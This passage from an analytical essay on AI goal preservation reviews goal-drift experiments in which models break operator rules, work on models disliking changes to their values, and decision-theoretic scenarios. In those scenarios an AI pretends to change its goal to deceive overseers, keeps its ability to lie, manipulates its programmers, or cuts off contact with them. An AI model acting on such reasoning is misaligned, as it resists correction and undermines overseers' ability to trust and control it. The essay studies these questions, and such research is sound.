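A harder version resembled the case of the accountant who comes to love the work. The models had to pursue profit first, only as a means of cutting emissions, and return to emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some of which included 64 quarters of profit-seeking. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. When Arike and colleagues added pressure towards profit and asked the models at the end what their goal was, GPT-4o mini named a goal other than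 the one it was assigned in a large majority of runs.

Arike and colleagues found signs that the models were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, a simpler explanation for the drift than an instrumental goal turning into a final one. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the conversation wasn't the main cause. When they instead replaced the model's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, the models carried on with what they had been doing and, unlike Marian, never decided to abandon their goal.

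Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models from 2025, which barely drifted from the goal of profit over 30 quarters. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted over the previous 30 quarters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently went back to the goal in the system prompt.

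In another experiment by Menon and colleagues, a model spent 15 quarters maximising profit before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. Menon and colleagues suggest that these two either didn't notice the new prompt or chose to follow the earlier conversation over it, so they may not have been defending their original goal. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting was much better at switching. A habit of copying the record could explain both why a model loses its goal after a bad record and why it keeps an outdated goal after a good one.

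Menon and colleagues regard drift as only partly a fault. A model that is deceptively pursuing a harmful goal is less dangerous if it can't stick to that goal for long, and a model that never drifts may be harder to correct.

A model's trained values can also work against the goal an operator gives it. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents twelve programming jobs in a row, under a standing rule that favoured one value over another. One rule put speed ahead of security by telling the agent to skip a fresh login check before sensitive operations in a payment system, while the code contained comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth job it was breaking the rule in every run, and a separate model that read the logs classified the violations as deliberate. When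 the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini showed little drift.

Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 mostly followed the rule about speed, but both it and GPT-5 mini often broke a rule against anonymising user records once the comments appealed to privacy. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite and broke a rule that protected privacy. In each case the model acted on the value it seemed to hold more strongly. This is a little like Gandhi's refusal, except that nobody was trying to change the models' values, so they had no need to protect them.

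### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Some newer experiments let models edit the text that guides them, which is closer to self-modification. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts. For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared from the first prompt onward in most runs, and in some runs they lasted through more than 100 changes. No model developed values that favoured deception or harm, even when it could choose its aims freely. The models differed more in whether and when they stopped editing, which depended mainly on the model rather than on what the researchers had asked it to improve.

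These results concern the values the models wrote down, which may reveal little about how they would act. GPT-4o kept its vocabulary of values through more than 100 rounds, but a blind judge couldn't tell its new versions from the previous ones. It may have kept its values partly because it changed almost nothing.

Assigned values were less stable in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026). Coding agents worked with values such as "openness" or "conservation", and in one experiment they could revise those values every round. With fixed values, openness led to the best average score and conservation to the worst. When the agents could revise them, openness did worse, conservation did better, and the range of average scores shrank to a third. In a preliminary reading, the revised statements were longer and more specific to the task. One would expect an agent to adapt instrumental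 goals to its task in this way. A value that a prompt labels as the agent's own does not necessarily work as a final goal.

### Preferences about having one's values changed

Greenblatt and colleagues (2024, cited by Arike and colleagues) showed that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values even when no prompt tells them to. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the same issue by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. They used the answers to calculate a utility for each outcome. They then added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things would reverse in the future, and counted a reversal as more severe if the present preference was stronger. Larger models tended to have a stronger dislike of severe reversals in particular. They caution that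 this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

It also isn't clear what the models were objecting to. A severe reversal might, for example, make the model prefer a devastating asteroid strike to a fall in poverty. Gandhi would reject that future because of what he would go on to do in it, but a model might give it a low rating just because the description mentions an asteroid strike.

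The argument for goal preservation also requires an agent whose goal guides all its choices, including whether to keep that goal. Language models fit this description only loosely. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, even the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little more than 60% of the time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou (2026) offered models rewards for good essays, translations and other writing, using outcomes the models had rated highly. A panel of other models graded the writing blind. Zhou concluded that coherent preferences in choice tests are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that even a model's ranking of countries changed with the context it was working in.

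A preference against change also makes no difference if the model has no say. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Gandhi can refuse the pill because someone offers it to him and tells him what it does, whereas the researchers altered Llama without offering it a choice.

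Even a model that did object might be repeating an objection from its training data. The story of Gandhi and the pill has been online for years, as have Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers, and language models learn from text of this kind. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data is one reason larger models have such similar utilities. When a model says it would rather keep its values, a researcher can't tell from the answer alone whether the model is working out what would happen if it lost them or repeating what it has read about how an AI would answer.

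## Reasons to change one's own goal, and goals that refer to the agent

Gandhi refuses the murder pill because of what he would do after taking it. In "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who swallows a drug for the same kind of reason. A robber breaks into the man's house and hears him calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children one by one unless he gets the gold in the safe within five minutes. Handing over the gold is dangerous, because the family could tell the police the make and number of the robber's car, which gives him a reason to kill them before he leaves. Ignoring him is dangerous too, since he may shoot one child to show that he means it.

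The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it before the robber can stop him. He staggers around the room and says, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." The robber tries torture, and the man begs him to continue. The robber can no longer use threats to get the man to open the safe, so he can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill anyone, since a man in this state is unlikely to write down the robber's license plate number.

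Parfit concludes that taking the drug is rational, although what the man does under its influence is irrational. The drug works only because the robber can see its effect, and the man wouldn't need it if he could act mad convincingly enough. Both points matter just as much for an AI that considers changing its goal.

### The exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom allowed

In his 2008 talk, Omohundro described three "odd cases" in which a system would want to change its utility function. All three arise because the function is a physical thing inside the machine. It takes up memory, so the system may delete parts it never expects to use. Others may be able to read it, so the system may add a term that values revenge, even revenge that sets back its other goals, and show it to a possible attacker. This could deter an attacker who might otherwise have gambled that the system wouldn't bother to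 retaliate. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman. In the third case, the function refers to itself.

Bostrom extended the idea from threats to promises. An agent may miss out on good deals if its partners can't trust it to do its part, so it might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let its partners verify this. It may also have a reason to change its goals to please or frustrate others who care what those goals are. Like Omohundro, Bostrom allows for an agent to have goals about its own goals.

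In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. It might adopt an altruistic goal because doing so would be evidence that the others had become altruistic too. But he points out that it could get the same result by always acting as if it had the altruistic goal. This is a useful test for the other cases, because an agent has no reason to change its goal if acting as if the goal had changed would do just as well.

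### The paperclip maker that learns to share

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a scenario in which it is not enough for an AI to act as if its goal had changed. Programmers give an experimental AI the sole goal of making paperclips. It unexpectedly raises its own intelligence to about the human level, and the programmers begin to worry that it will one day turn them into paperclips. They would rather not switch it off, because it will make them rich and famous, so they ask it what would calm their fears.

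The AI considers promising to look after its programmers. But it would break the promise once it no longer feared the off switch, and the programmers would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. Later it sees that people other than the programmers have reason to fear it, and it changes the weights to a third each for paperclips, the programmers and humanity. When the programmers read that an AI might pretend to be friendly until it is too strong to stop, it makes its code easier for them to understand. Because its goals have changed, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is able to.

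Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most such cases:

1. The AI expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it changes that function.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Others can observe its utility function, at least in part.

The first condition seems impossible to meet. Let π be the best behaviour according to the old function, U, and π′ the best behaviour according to the new function, U′. The change is worthwhile only if π′ scores higher than π on U, but π is by definition the best behaviour on U. And if π′ were better, the AI could keep U and behave as π′ prescribes.

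Miller and colleagues answer that the better behaviour can include changing the AI's utility function, U. In their example, a villain has a gun and a "neuroscanner" that reads utility functions. He will shoot the AI and destroy everything it values unless it adopts the function he wants. No behaviour that leaves U in place will satisfy him.

Suppose that if the AI openly keeps its goal, there is a 10% chance that people will let it run, and it will then make 1,000 paperclips. If it visibly changes its goal to share its resources with people, the chance rises to 90%, and it will make 500. Keeping the goal is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 expected paperclips, and changing it is worth 0.9 × 500 = 450. If the AI kept the old goal but behaved generously, people who read the goal would still let it run with only a 10% chance, so it could expect 0.1 × 500 = 50. The gain comes from how people respond when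 they see the new goal. The best plan as measured by U therefore begins with rewriting U, and π looked optimal only because the option of rewriting U was left out.

The 450 depends on people being able to tell a real change from a pretended one. If they can't, the AI has a third option:

| What the AI does | If people trust an apparent change | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Openly keeps its goal | 100 | 100 |
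| Really shares its goal | 450 | 50 |
| Pretends to share it | 900 | 100 |

Pretending is never worse than the other two options, and it is much better if people are trusting. People who work this out will stop treating an apparent change as evidence. Then only the right-hand column applies, where a real change is worth less than no change. The AI ends up with 100 expected paperclips, although it would have accepted 450.

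Inspection can make the bargain work again. If people detect a pretence half of the time and always switch off an AI they catch, pretending is worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 450, the same as really sharing. If they detect it more often, really sharing is worth more. The AI in the story really changes its goal because it considered pretending and judged that it was too likely to be caught. Miller and colleagues expect many AIs to look for ways to prove that their goals have changed, and to prefer utility functions that outsiders can easily verify.

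Even a real change of goal may not last, because the AI could first hide a program that restores its old goal once the danger has passed. The changed AI would not want this, so in the story it searches its own code for such a program. It can't rely on its memory of never having written one, because its earlier self might have falsified that memory. It briefly considers destroying itself to be safe, but decides that the risk is too small. People who know that the AI could have hidden such a program have less reason to trust the change, so the AI gains less from making it.

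### What repeated changes can do to a goal

An agent that judges each change by its current goal can still end up with a goal very different from its original one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each adopting a function that gives both products a weight of one half. A powerful third AI, whose goal is to promote thumbtacks and eliminate paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while surrender would lead to 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By the shared function, war scores 100 and surrender scores 150, so both surrender. The former paperclip maximiser now works to rid the universe of paperclips, although each change was rational by the goal it had at the time.

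It could have prevented this by including in the first change a clause forbidding any later change that was worse by its original goal. But the thumbtack maximiser would then have had less reason to trust it, because part of the old goal would still affect its decisions.

These changes don't always make an agent more honest. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its reports and always raids. If everyone knows that it can't lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Suppose the AI loses 10 if the fields are raided and 100 if the castle is destroyed.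 An AI that can lie always loses 10, while one that can't loses 50 on average, so the AI would do better to keep its ability to lie.

A paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents could even benefit from them by visibly giving itself a strong aversion to green paperclips. The hostile agents will then produce green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of maximising paperclips.

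### How much depends on the company an AI keeps

Miller and colleagues distinguish three kinds of environment that affect how much an AI will change its own goal. An AI that is by far the most powerful agent has no need to please anyone, so it keeps its goal. If a few others are powerful enough to matter, it will probably change its goal somewhat. In a hyper-competitive environment, where an AI that does slightly worse than its peers will die, it may give up almost all of its original goal.

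They model that last environment as a game in which AIs meet in random pairs every day. Each AI devotes a fraction *p* of its utility function to being the kind of partner others want, and the rest to its own concerns. A higher *p* brings in more resources, so an AI that keeps more of its utility function for a goal such as making paperclips falls behind and dies, and *p* climbs towards one. The result assumes that all the AIs have the same technology and that they don't agree to limit the competition. These are strong assumptions, and the second is doubtful because AIs that can read each other's goals could also check whether everyone was respecting a limit on *p*. Miller and colleagues admit that visible goals would make such an agreement more stable, but an AI might still cheat in a way that only one neighbour could see.

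They present these examples as a problem for the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. On the strong reading, nearly every such pair is possible in any given environment, while on the weak reading, nearly every pair is possible in at least one environment. The examples count only against the strong reading. Among powerful rivals, an AI's goal will come to depend on its intelligence, because a more intelligent AI better understands what it could gain by changing its goal. The weak reading survives because an AI without rivals could still be highly intelligent and want only paperclips.

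This does little to undermine Bostrom's claim, since his "could in principle" is closer to the weak reading. Miller and colleagues write that nothing in their analysis weakens the case for concern about advanced AI. Under their second condition, people can bargain over an AI's goal only while it still needs something from them, so the result offers people little reassurance.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a more extreme bargain. A stronger AI that cares about ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser, reads its source code and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The stronger AI threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses, and promises to create and maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser obeys. The maximiser obeys because doing so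 leads to more paperclips.

Häggström notes that this works whether the prisoner judges acts by what they cause or by what they are evidence for, the two classical approaches to decision theory. It apparently fails for functional decision theory, a newer approach that aims partly to make agents immune to blackmail. Parfit had already observed that, among people who can't deceive each other, the answer to someone who always carries out threats is to become someone who always ignores them, because threatening such a person gains nothing. Apart from special situations like these, Häggström expects an AI to change its final goal rarely or never.

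### Goals about the agent's own mind

Some goals give an agent a reason to change itself even when no one else is observing it. Bostrom concedes that an intelligent mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid" might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence* but says it is false if taken literally. One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Another relies on Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent system of rules that can handle arithmetic has a true statement it can't prove. An agent might want to prove such a statement for the more intelligent being it could become. If it became that being, it couldn't prove the statement.

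Armstrong therefore defends a narrower thesis, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to handle. He also doubts that an agent that wanted to be inefficient could have become intelligent.

Omohundro's talk describes an agent whose utility is the total future time during which the utility function stored inside it equals zero. If this function stays in place forever, it has no consistent value. If it is never zero, the total time at zero is zero, so its value must be zero. If it is zero at some moment, there can be no time at zero after that moment, but then its value must also be zero at every later moment, which adds time at zero. The agent can avoid the contradiction and get the highest possible score by replacing the function with one that always returns zero.

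Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, presents such self-referential contradictions as one of four challenges to the general theory. Another is the physicist Max Tegmark's argument about what goals could mean in physical terms. The theory combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that nearly all final goals give an agent the same instrumental reasons, such as reasons to improve itself and to preserve its goal. The desire to be stupid conflicts with the orthogonality thesis because it can't stay combined with high intelligence, and with the second claim because it gives the agent a reason to make itself worse. Omohundro's function conflicts with goal preservation because the agent best satisfies the function by getting rid of it. Häggström calls the criticisms "far from conclusive" and takes them as a reason for caution about the theory's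 predictions.

Defenders of the theory can point out that the words "more or less" allow for a few freakish exceptions. A forum post, *self reference breaks the orthogonality thesis*, argues that the exceptions are much broader. A powerful AI that acts on the real world is part of that world, so its model of the world must include itself. The post concludes that the AI's goal must also include protecting that model, or the AI will corrupt the model instead of changing the world. Commenters replied that a paperclip maximiser already has an instrumental reason to keep its model accurate. It would use its still-accurate model to evaluate any plan to corrupt that model, and would foresee that the plan leads to few paperclips. The commenters seem to be right, because an agent can have beliefs about itself without having a final goal about itself.

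One commenter also suggested that an agent with a goal about its own intelligence could build a separate machine of unlimited intelligence to pursue that goal. So the agent that wants to be stupid might still build a highly intelligent machine, if only to prevent others from making the agent smarter.

Some goals about one's own mind are ordinary, however. Bostrom mentions an agent whose final goal is to become an agent motivated by compassion. He also describes someone who decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake, although they don't particularly value it yet and may not even like children. They may want to become a person who cares about someone else in this way, or they may want the experience of parenthood, which brings the change of goals with it. Millions of people make this choice, and few of them would compare it to taking Gandhi's pill.

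So the exceptions matter little for goals like making paperclips, which concern only the outside world, but they reveal a gap in the argument for goal preservation when a goal concerns the agent itself. The argument assumes that agents judge a change of goal by the goal they have when they choose, and the paperclip maker, the prospective parent and even the agent with Omohundro's function all do so. This leads to preservation only if the present goal would be achieved less well after the agent gave it up, and for a goal about the agent's own mind, that depends on what the goal is.

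Omohundro thought that a system with a utility function that refers to itself was "probably not the sort of system we want to design". This is certainly true of his own example, but designers might well want an AI whose final goal was to have whatever goals its makers approved of. Such an AI would give up G3 when its makers asked, for the same reason that an AI certain of G3 would refuse. It could also satisfy its goal by persuading them to approve of the goals it already had.

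## A goal treated as a hypothesis about something outside the agent

An AI that wanted only to have goals its makers approved of could achieve this by manipulating its makers. Yudkowsky's 2001 design study includes a scene of this kind, as well as the story of the AI that planned to turn the universe into copies of its programmer. Both are among four short dialogues that show how different AI designs respond to the same instruction, "Love thy mommy and daddy". In all four, the AI's first idea is to make the copies.

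The AI with the simplest design understands the programmer but refuses to revise its goal. When he protests that this isn't what he meant by "love", it replies, "So what?" It treats its goal as right by definition, so what he meant is just another fact about the world, and knowing it doesn't help the AI produce copies.

In the next dialogue, the programmers try to fix this by adding a goal above the first. The AI decides that its real goal is to maximise the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system, and that loving him was only a means to this. It therefore offers to rewire his brain and to convert whole galaxies into satisfied brains. He objects that the things he is satisfied with matter, not the satisfaction itself. The AI agrees that he dislikes the plan, but replies that he won't once his brain is rewired. The same fault remains at the higher level because the new goal is as fixed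 as the old one.

Another AI assumes its goal code was meant to reflect what a sane programmer would want. It gives weight to its programmer's words only because they are usually a good guide to that, and if he changes his mind, it takes this as a sign that he has probably learned something. When he objects to its goal, the AI agrees at once to revise it and apologises, but it has already transformed the Midwest during their conversation. It accepts correction readily, but until it is corrected, it acts on its best guess as if it were certain.

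Only the last AI stops to think. It remembers getting goals wrong before, and reckons that checking will delay it by ten seconds if it is right, while not checking will destroy the Midwest if it is wrong. It asks, and the programmer says, "Jeepers, no!" Almost any plausible numbers would support asking. Suppose the AI is 99% sure, and destroying the Midwest by mistake is a million times as bad as a ten-second delay. The expected harm of acting at once is equivalent to 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 delays, while asking causes one. Besides doubting its goal, the AI had to know roughly how bad a mistake would be, which it had learned by going over similar cases with the programmer.

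### Three ways to describe a purpose

The last AI's design includes external reference semantics, in which the stored goal is a set of hypotheses about something outside the AI. Yudkowsky explains the idea by comparing three ways in which an AI might describe what it is doing. Suppose it stores its goal, friendliness, in a file called G0025, which currently tells it to fulfil people's requests and not to violate their wishes. The AI might be trying to achieve:

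- whatever G0025 contains;
- fulfilled requests and respected wishes, which is what G0025 contains now;
- something outside itself, which the words in G0025 describe approximately.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a shopper's list has milk and eggs on it. The shopper's goal may be to buy whatever is on the list, to buy milk and eggs, or to buy what the household needs, with the list as the best available guide. On most days, all three goals lead to buying milk and eggs. But a shopper who only wants to match the list can do so by crossing everything out and buying nothing. One who wants milk and eggs gains nothing by changing the list, but won't welcome a call saying that the family needs bread instead. One who wants to buy what the household needs also gains nothing by changing the list, and has good reason to take the call.

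An AI that pursues whatever the file G0025 contains can succeed by rewriting the file. If it imagines replacing the contents with an easier goal and then achieving that goal, it counts the imagined future as a success. Yudkowsky calls this a wireheading error, in which an agent pursues the indicator of success instead of success itself. Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agent made the same error when it gave itself a utility function that always returned 1.

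An AI that pursues the current description won't do this, because rewriting the file wouldn't get any requests fulfilled. But it will resist its programmers when they try to correct the description, for the same reason the AI with three goals refused to give up G3.

If the description is only an approximation, both problems should disappear. Rewriting the file wouldn't change the thing it describes, so the AI has no reason to rewrite it. When the programmers say the description is wrong, they are giving the AI useful information about that thing.

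Yudkowsky argues that an AI can aim at something beyond its own description, even though it can only think about that thing through its own thoughts. The same is true of every thought about the world. If an AI changes its concept of the sky from blue to green, it will predict a green sky, but its camera will still show a blue one. The AI can refer to the real sky without special access to it, as long as it treats the sky and its concept of the sky as separate things. The comparison works less well for friendliness, because no camera can show an AI that its idea of friendliness is wrong, and at first its only evidence is what the programmers tell it.

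### What the programmer's answer is worth

The design therefore treats the programmers rather like measuring instruments. The AI believes that they know what friendliness is and that this knowledge causes them to type what they do. The example in which approval raises the AI's confidence in an action X from 90% to 99.86% depends on how often they would type each answer. Here is how the 100,000 possible worlds divide:

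| | Programmer says "friendly" | Programmer says "unfriendly" | Programmer says nothing | All worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unfriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |
| Chance that X is friendly | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% | 90% |

Each percentage is calculated from a single column. If the AI hears "X is unfriendly", for example, it must be in one of 9,009 worlds, and X is unfriendly in 9,000 of them, or 99.90%. One sentence from the programmer is enough to reverse a belief that the AI held with 90% confidence.

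The AI also treats silence as slight evidence of consent, which Yudkowsky calls an unintended consequence. This could be dangerous, because the figures hold only if the programmer has noticed X. If he is asleep, his silence is not evidence of consent, and an AI that didn't allow for this would wrongly become more confident while he slept.

In the same table, the AI does something unfriendly in 10,000 worlds if it does X without consulting him. If it tells him first and stops only when he objects, it does something unfriendly in 1,000 worlds and misses a good action in only nine. If it waits for his explicit approval, it does something unfriendly in only 100 worlds but misses a good action in 18,000. The best policy depends on how much worse a bad action is than a missed good one.

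The AI gains nothing by tricking or forcing the programmer into approving. If it made him type "X is friendly" whether or not that was true, he would type it in all 100,000 worlds, so the chance that X is friendly would still be 90%. *Superintelligence 21*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes the same point about an owner who keeps calling an AI's actions "friendly". An AI trained by reward might come to want to hear the word as often as possible, but an AI that treats the word as evidence of something hidden would only weaken that evidence by tricking the owner into saying it.

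### The reason to keep asking

An AI also needs to consider that its whole description of friendliness might be wrong. Suppose a possible future has a 90% chance of fitting the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct. Yudkowsky multiplies these to get an 81% chance that the future is friendly. Strictly, this is the chance that the future fits the description and the description is correct, since the future could also be friendly by luck even if the description is wrong.

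For most decisions, the doubt about the description makes no difference. If another future has an 80% chance of fitting the description, its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. The AI would prefer the first future with or without the doubt, because the doubt reduces both chances in the same proportion.

The doubt does matter when a decision affects what the AI will learn. Suppose the AI can cut off contact with its programmers, who would otherwise find and correct a wrong description half the time. If it cuts them off, the chance of a friendly future stays at 81%. If it stays in contact, its description has a 95% chance of ending up correct, and the chance of a friendly future rises to 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%. An AI that was certain of its description would calculate a 90% chance either way, or a lower chance for staying in contact if it thought the programmers might change the description.

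Even if the AI doesn't know what its description of friendliness has missed, it can reason that the programmers are likely to know what friendliness is and that it can find out by asking them. If that is too abstract, it can consider the possibilities one by one. In Yudkowsky's example, friendliness might turn out to be X or Y, and in either case the AI has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks and a 50% chance if it doesn't.

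Yudkowsky insists that the AI's willingness to be corrected should come from this kind of reasoning. He rejects giving it a separate goal of letting the programmers make changes, because that would repeat the mistake that led to the satisfied galaxies. The drawback is that the AI has less reason to listen as it becomes more certain of its goal or less convinced that the programmers know something it doesn't.

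### Probabilities that are only weights

Yudkowsky warns that a system that only attaches adjustable "probabilities" to its goals is equivalent to one that has several goals of different strengths, where certain events change the strengths. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one", he writes. The goals would probably become stand-ins for whatever signals adjust them, and those signals would then be right by definition.

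A simple case shows the difference. A gardening robot stores 60% beside "plant trees" and 40% beside "plant hedges". In a day it can plant ten trees or two hedges, and each plant counts for 1. Its owner is about to say which she wants, and the robot will then be sure of her answer and act on it. It expects a 60% chance of hearing "trees". It could also ignore her, or trick her into saying "trees". The table gives the value the robot would put on each option.

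| What the 60% and 40% are | Ignore her | Listen to her | Trick her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities about what she wants | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Strengths of two goals, judged by their present strengths | 6 | 3.92 | 6 |
| Strengths of two goals, judged by their later strengths | 6 | 6.8 | 10 |

If the numbers are real probabilities, listening is best. The robot will plant ten trees if she wants trees and two hedges if she wants hedges, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. Tricking her doesn't change what she wants, so it is worth no more than ignoring her.

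If the numbers are strengths and the robot judges outcomes by its present strengths, ten trees are worth 6 to it and two hedges only 0.8. Listening has a 0.4 chance of turning it into a robot that plants hedges, so listening is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 3.92, and the robot would rather not hear the answer. If it judges by the strengths it will have later, hearing "trees" makes ten trees worth 10, so it will do what it can to hear that word. With the owner away, though, all three robots would plant trees, so an observer couldn't tell them apart.

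An AI that learns its goal from examples can end up pursuing the signal in a similar way. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes a thought experiment in which one person puts objects in front of an AI's webcam and another presses a button for each strawberry. They want the AI to learn what a strawberry is, but the examples also fit other concepts, such as things that come from strawberry farms, things that make the second person think of strawberries, and any series of events that ends with someone pressing the button.

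More examples may make this worse. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. A theory about what leads to button presses can explain this label, but no fact about strawberries can. An AI that tries to predict the labels as accurately as possible will therefore learn about the banana peel. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the best predictor ends up including a model of the person who labels the examples.

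The webcam creates a further ambiguity because the AI receives only pixels, never a strawberry. If it learns to want the pixels, it might put a picture of a strawberry in front of the camera. *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* treats giving an AI a goal about the cause of its data, rather than the data itself, as an open problem. Testing won't necessarily reveal which goal the AI has learned. Arbital's *Environmental goals* points out that if a sensor reading always matches the thing it measures, an agent that pursues the reading will look just like one that pursues the thing.

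In the comments on *Superintelligence 21*, one reader used this to object to the whole approach. If shouting "Friendly!" makes something a positive example, then torturing the supervisor until they shout it is a valid way to generalise from the examples. Another reader replied that shouting makes something a training example but doesn't make it friendly. The reply is correct for an AI that already treats the shouting as evidence of something else, but it doesn't show that training would produce such an AI, which the objector doubted.

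### What the hypotheses are about

If an AI treats its goal as a set of hypotheses about something outside itself, those hypotheses have to be about something in particular. Yudkowsky admits that the basic design "leaves unspecified where Friendliness content actually comes from". His example is a traffic-control AI that pursues "Travelness". Its programmers never state a general rule, but tell it, one vehicle at a time, that getting that vehicle to its destination at 40 miles per hour is "Travelly". A falling refrigerator hits all the programmers before they have mentioned vehicle 4,145.

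If the AI assumes that Travelness is reasonably orderly, like most things in the world, it will expect the answer to be 40 again. But it might take Travelness to be whatever the programmers say it is when they say it. Then there is no answer for vehicle 4,145 until they speak, and the AI could change what is Travelly by controlling what they say. The programmers' statements about thousands of vehicles are consistent with both interpretations.

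Philosophers of language have studied a similar problem with names and descriptions. *Some questions about Naming and Necessity*, a thread on a philosophy forum, quotes Saul Kripke on an example of Keith Donnellan's. Someone at a party says, "The man over there with the champagne in his glass is happy", but the man is drinking water. The speaker still means that man, even if someone else in the room does have champagne. So a person can mean a particular thing while describing it wrongly, which is what external reference semantics requires of an AI. Friendliness is harder to pick out than the man at the party, because nobody can see it.

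Perhaps the designers can supply the connection. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a language model's words can refer to things because of what its designers intended it to do. This might work well for the word "strawberry", since we already have a good idea of what we should mean by it. *identify goal concept* can therefore set that philosophical question aside and discuss how to teach an AI the word. By contrast, the designers of a friendly AI may intend it to pursue whatever is really good for people without knowing what that is, or may disagree about it. If the AI's words get their meaning from the designers' intentions, the AI has the same problem.

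On another view, a name refers through an unbroken chain of use that leads back to the thing named. Mandelkern and Linzen applied a version of this view to language models in 2024, and Baggio and Murphy argue against that version. The chain for "Aristotle" leads back to a man whom people could point to, while the chain for "friendliness" in this sense leads back to Yudkowsky and his colleagues, who coined the term for something they were still trying to describe.

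The AI's own description must therefore help identify what its goal refers to, which limits how wrong the description can be. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky recalls being convinced in 1999 that he knew nothing about morality, so that for all he knew it might require human extinction. He came to reject this view with the help of the philosopher Donald Davidson's remark that someone who is wrong about nearly everything to do with beavers has no beliefs about beavers at all. An AI can suppose that a tenth of its description is wrong and ask about that part, but if it supposed that the whole description might be wrong, it could not say what it was asking about.

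The thing a goal describes might also not exist. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to actually be happy and wouldn't be satisfied with only believing it. If ghosts don't exist, an AI that tried to help could have a well-calibrated opinion about what the person believed and still have no ghosts to make happy.

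Even if the thing a goal refers to exists, the AI may be able to change it. Demski (2021), in a follow-up of the same name, notes that an AI with the goal of satisfying human values could make its task easier by manipulating those values. Under external reference semantics, an AI gains nothing by changing its own goal file, but if that file describes something in people's heads, the AI could gain by changing people. Yudkowsky tried to rule this out by defining friendliness so that manipulating a programmer's brain wouldn't change what counts as friendly.

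Yudkowsky's definition was a moral philosophy that would not depend on who the programmers were, built on traits nearly all humans share. In a message to the SL4 list in June 2002, he called the programmers' own ethics an "interim approximation" that the AI could rely on until it was intelligent enough to work out the rest. He summed up the AI's real target as "Be the AI that the best possible programmer would have built." If many programmers tied for best, the AI should be what a typical one of them would have built.

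This specifies what the AI's hypotheses are about, but it assumes that the best programmers would largely agree. If half would call X friendly and half would call it unfriendly, there is no fact for the AI to be 90% sure of. Using a typical programmer's judgment would produce an answer, but only because the designers had chosen that rule. To find out whether the best programmers would agree, the AI would have to start by asking its actual programmers.

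## An agent that doubts the people who made it

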